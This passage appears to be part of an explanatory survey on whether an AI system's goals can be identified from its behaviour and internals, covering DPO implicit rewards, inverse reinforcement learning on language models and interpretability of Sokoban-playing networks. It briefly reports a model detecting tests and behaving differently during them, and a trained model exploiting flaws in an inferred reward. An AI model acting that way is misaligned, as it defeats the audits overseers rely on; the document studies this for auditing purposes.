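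The width of each range is the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. If 95% of the training patients already had high blood pressure, each range would be only 5 percentage points wide, and the observer could often tell which treatment the AI would choose. Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds are the best possible, and that observing the AI in more environments can narrow them. But if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however the AI behaved in training.

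They also relax the assumptions about the AI's beliefs and goal. For each treatment, the table shows the success rate the AI expects from it minus the rate it expects from the other treatment, in the worst case. If one of these numbers were above zero, the observer could rule out the other treatment.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0 | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
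| Correct beliefs about training, and health as the goal | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs about training that may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A different goal that is met for at least 90% of healthy patients | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| A goal with no known relation to health | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the AI has learned to pursue its own measure of health, which usually agrees with the one its developers track. The observer doesn't need to know whether the two measures will still agree in the new setting, because the bounds already allow for disagreement. In the last row, the bounds are as wide as they can be, so the observer can't tell from the AI's behavior in training which treatment it will choose.

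## What outputs and internals reveal about the goals of trained networks

An AI system's behavior in training might not constrain its choices in a new setting at all, but anyone with a copy of a language model can run it on any prompt and read the exact probability of each possible answer. They can also examine and change the network's internals.

### A language model as its own reward model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually a copy of it from before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method (DPO) that needs no separate reward model.

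Let x be the prompt, y the answer, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best language model is then

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a softmax agent that starts from the reference model's habits instead of from equal probabilities. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. DPO adjusts the language model until the first term, the "implicit reward", predicts people's choices.

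Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Such rewards lead to the same comparisons and the same best language model. DPO selects the only reward in each group of equivalent rewards for which the normalizing constant Z(x) is 1 for every prompt.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a polite and a rude answer, people's rewards for these are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The trained model then gives the polite answer 73% of the time, so the implicit rewards are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. These implicit rewards would be the same if people's rewards were 101 and 100. They show that the polite answer is better by 1, but not whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

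This ambiguity does no harm if the aim is to train a good language model. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with a separate reward model.

The implicit reward depends on the reference model. This matters to an observer who wants to know a finished model's goals, because the same model has a different implicit reward for each reference the observer might assume. If the assumed reference gives all answers equal probability, the implicit reward is the log-policy reward plus a constant.

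### Rewards for single tokens

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, therefore treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Choosing a token adds it to the text, and there is no discounting. For a model that is optimal under the RLHF objective, the implicit reward of a token is

β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

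This reward is the true reward plus potential shaping with Φ = V, so by the shaping theorem it has the same best policy. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the Q-values that the scores represent. The potential corresponds to this number, which can be chosen separately for every possible beginning of a text.

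Suppose a reply consists of "thank" or "bless" followed by "you" or "them", and only "thank you" earns a reward of 1. The reference model chooses each word with probability 0.5, and β = 1.

| Word | True reward | Probability after training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thank" | 0 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| "you" after "thank" | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The value of "thank" is purely instrumental, but the implicit rewards make it look valuable in itself. The rewards add up to 0.64 instead of 1, and the missing 0.36 is the value of the starting state.

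Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues examined the implicit token rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The rewards singled out the altered words, although people had compared only whole summaries. The example is promising, but it doesn't show whether those words are bad in themselves or only make a good summary harder to complete.

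In ordinary text generation, shaping cannot cause the kind of failure we saw when the two actions at A swapped effects. Choosing a token always adds that token to the text, so the dynamics never change. This no longer holds when a model searches the web or runs commands, because what comes next then depends on the outside world.

The same structure appears in models trained only to imitate examples. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that the log-probability of each token in such a model equals a task reward plus a potential term that cancels out over the whole text.

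### How well implicit rewards generalize

In theory, the implicit reward can represent any reward up to these harmless changes, but in practice it is often less accurate on new answers than a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) attributes this gap to differences in how the two kinds of model compute a reward.

*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of how well reward models generalize across diverse preferences, gives a similar result. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored 55.4 on average, while four separate reward models scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models came from different developers and differed in more than the type of reward, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause of the gap. An earlier benchmark found that DPO models were strong judges of reasoning tasks.

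Poor generalization is a different problem from non-identifiability. Two rewards can rank the answers in every training comparison the same way and still rank new answers differently. Collecting comparisons of those new answers would distinguish the two rewards, but no number of comparisons would reveal the prompt-dependent constant.

### Recovering a training objective from outputs

Researchers have also tried to use a language model's outputs to infer the reward it was trained on. They usually train the model themselves, so they can check the inferred reward against the true one.

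In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using rewards from a toxicity classifier. They then inferred a reward for each model by looking for a weighted sum of the original network's features that scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones. The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic held-out sentences with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger.

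They also used the inferred rewards to train new models. The smaller model's rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.7% with the original reward and to 6.2% with the inferred one. The larger model's rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.2% and 22.3%, respectively, so the match there is weak evidence. The method also relied on knowing the goal in advance, since its training examples already contrasted toxic with non-toxic text. An auditor who didn't know what goal a model had learned would first have to guess which contrast to examine.

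Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but assigned different scores, with some mainly punishing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. The researchers call this ambiguity a strength because the different rewards might reflect different human preferences. That interpretation is doubtful because a single classifier supplied the true reward, and adding a constant turns a reward that punishes toxic text into one that rewards harmless text without changing which output is best.

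In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to measure the ambiguity instead. They start with a broad probability distribution over the feature weights and update it with pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from the original. If the distribution is still wide after the update, many rewards fit the outputs. They tested the method on models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on toxicity.

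The distribution narrowed steadily over five batches of data. A language model trained on the reward inferred from the first batch alone exploited the reward's flaws, avoiding toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off. Rewards from later batches led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. In a harder second test, on helpfulness, the inferred reward predicted which of two outputs came from the trained model 72.5% of the time for a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

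These results show that more data can remove harmful uncertainty, but only under strong assumptions. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer alone, which excludes the prompt-dependent amounts that comparisons can't reveal. If this assumption is false, the distribution can still narrow around a wrong reward. Their finding that uncertainty was higher for unusual inputs, with a correlation of 0.989, is less informative than it looks. When the weights are uncertain, the uncertainty of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features, so inputs far from the training data get uncertain scores almost automatically.

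### Better predictions, worse rewards

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The paper compares this method with two standard ones on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The table gives the chance that the inferred reward ranks a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one, and the inferred reward's distance from the true reward. This distance ranges from 0 to 2 and doesn't change when a constant is added to either reward or its scale changes.

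| Method | Correct ranking | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with true labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found without labels | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

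The method with the best rankings is further from the true reward than either standard method. A score can rank every toxic text below every harmless one and still be wrong about how much worse one toxic text is than another. Patel and colleagues write that finding failures without labels gave the lowest distance to the true reward, but this doesn't match their own numbers. The methods that came closest used the true labels, which contain information about the reward that the model's outputs did not.

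Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra weight shrinks the set of rewards that fit. But a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. In some pairs, the trained model's output may by chance be the more toxic one. Requiring the inferred reward to rank such a pair the other way rules out the true reward.

*rePIRL* (2026) applies IRL to language models that reason step by step, and looks for a reward from the same family as the reference reward rather than the exact reward. One purpose is to combine the inferred reward with others in further training. Shaping does not interfere with this, but scale matters, since an inferred reward that is ten times too large could outweigh the others.

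All these methods assume that the outputs they examine are typical of the model. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumption fails if a model can detect tests and behaves differently during them. A finite set of tests then doesn't determine what the model does elsewhere. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) proposes estimating the whole set of rewards that fit a model's behavior and using it to bound the probability of harmful actions in new conditions. It leaves open the question of when such rewards are identifiable.

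### Two reasons for the same call

An agent's internals can provide evidence that is missing from its behavior. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the theorem for recovering a world model from a capable agent's choices does not show whether or how the agent represents that model internally.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the possible benefit with a poker game. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and must call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, one of his 990 possible hands. Although he has been betting very confidently, Alice calls.

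Alice may want to win money, in which case she has looked at the cards and concluded that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she has looked at his confidence and concluded that she will probably lose. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but Alice is rational in either case, given what she believes about Bob's hand.

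If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the question. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%.

This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Someone could rename "chance of winning" to "chance of losing" throughout the code without changing any of the program's moves. To interpret the program, the observer has to find out what each quantity tracks, and in a brain or a neural network the quantities don't come with names.

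Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could watch Alice when she knows what Bob holds. If she calls with a hand she knows will lose, she probably wants him to win. But this conclusion rests on the normative assumption that she is trying to get what she wants.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Researchers have found plans inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure.

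*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. The probes could predict the network's upcoming moves. This alone doesn't show that the network uses the information, since probes can also detect patterns that don't affect its decisions.

The researchers therefore changed the network's internal activity. In puzzles with a short route and a longer one, they added the network's own pattern for certain directions at some squares and its pattern for "never" at others. The network then formed and carried out the worse plan they had chosen. This is good evidence that the patterns help determine what the network does.

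*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineers much of the mechanism that builds the plan in such a network. It traces how the representation of future moves develops and which parts of the network extend it.

These experiments show more about how a network pursues its goal than about what the goal is. The researchers already knew the aim of the game, and changing the plan would not have revealed it if they hadn't. In the two-state world, for example, the B-seeker and the mover both plan to move when at A. Overwriting this step with "stay" would keep both at A, even though one's goal is to be at B and the other's is to move.

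Changing a belief would be more informative. If the experimenter made both agents expect that moving from A leaves them at A, only the mover would keep moving, as in a transition revaluation.

### What changing a reward would reveal

If an experimenter could find and change a network's stored reward, they would see what its planner returns for other rewards. An observer of a person never sees this.

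Suppose the experimenter swaps the stored rewards for staying at A and staying at B. The table shows how this affects the five planner-reward pairs that fit the policy "move at A, stay at B".

| Planner | Behavior after the swap |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Stays at A, moves at B |
| Negated optimal | Stays at A, moves at B |
| Indifferent | Moves at A, stays at B, as before |
| Greedy | No preference in either state |
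| Negated greedy | No preference in either state |

The swap separates the optimal planner from the indifferent and greedy ones, but no change to the reward could separate it from its negation, because the negated planner paired with the negated reward always fits too. If a network picks the action with the lowest value of some internal number, that number could be a penalty that the network rationally minimizes or a reward that it irrationally minimizes. The mechanism is the same under both descriptions, just as Alice's program is the same whatever its variables are called.

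The experiment may also be impossible, because learned values add terminal and instrumental value together, and a network that stores only the totals has no separate reward to swap. The Sokoban experiments changed a plan, which is much easier to check against behavior than a reward is.

### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation may fit a network's internals, even when the network has a clear structure. Such an explanation has two parts, an algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for good explanations select only one, using a setting small enough to list all the incompatible candidates and check each against the criteria. Several candidates passed at every stage of the process.

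Suppose a network contains two copies of a part that detects danger, and either copy is enough to trigger the right response. An experimenter who keeps only the first copy will find that the network still works, and so will one who keeps only the second. Each could report that their copy is where the network detects danger.

The algorithm can be ambiguous too. In the two-state world, a part that is active only at B might represent being at B or not being at A. A third state would distinguish the two, but the experimenter has to think of testing it.

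*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that non-identifiability causes several known failures of interpretability research. Explanations that fit the same data can disagree completely about new data, and small choices in the method can change which one a researcher finds. The risk of finding a false explanation that happens to fit also grows with the number of candidates. The paper acknowledges that identifiability is only an analogy here, because nobody has yet formalized interpretability as a problem of statistical inference.

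One reply is to set stricter standards for explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be falsifiable and to describe the causal process from input to output. Such standards exclude many candidate explanations, and each new intervention can exclude more, but more than one may still remain.

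Another reply is that explanations may not need to be unique, just as rewards often don't. Two explanations might locate a Sokoban network's plan in different places and still agree about which squares the agent will cross. Either is good enough for predicting the route, but erasing the plan requires finding every copy of it.
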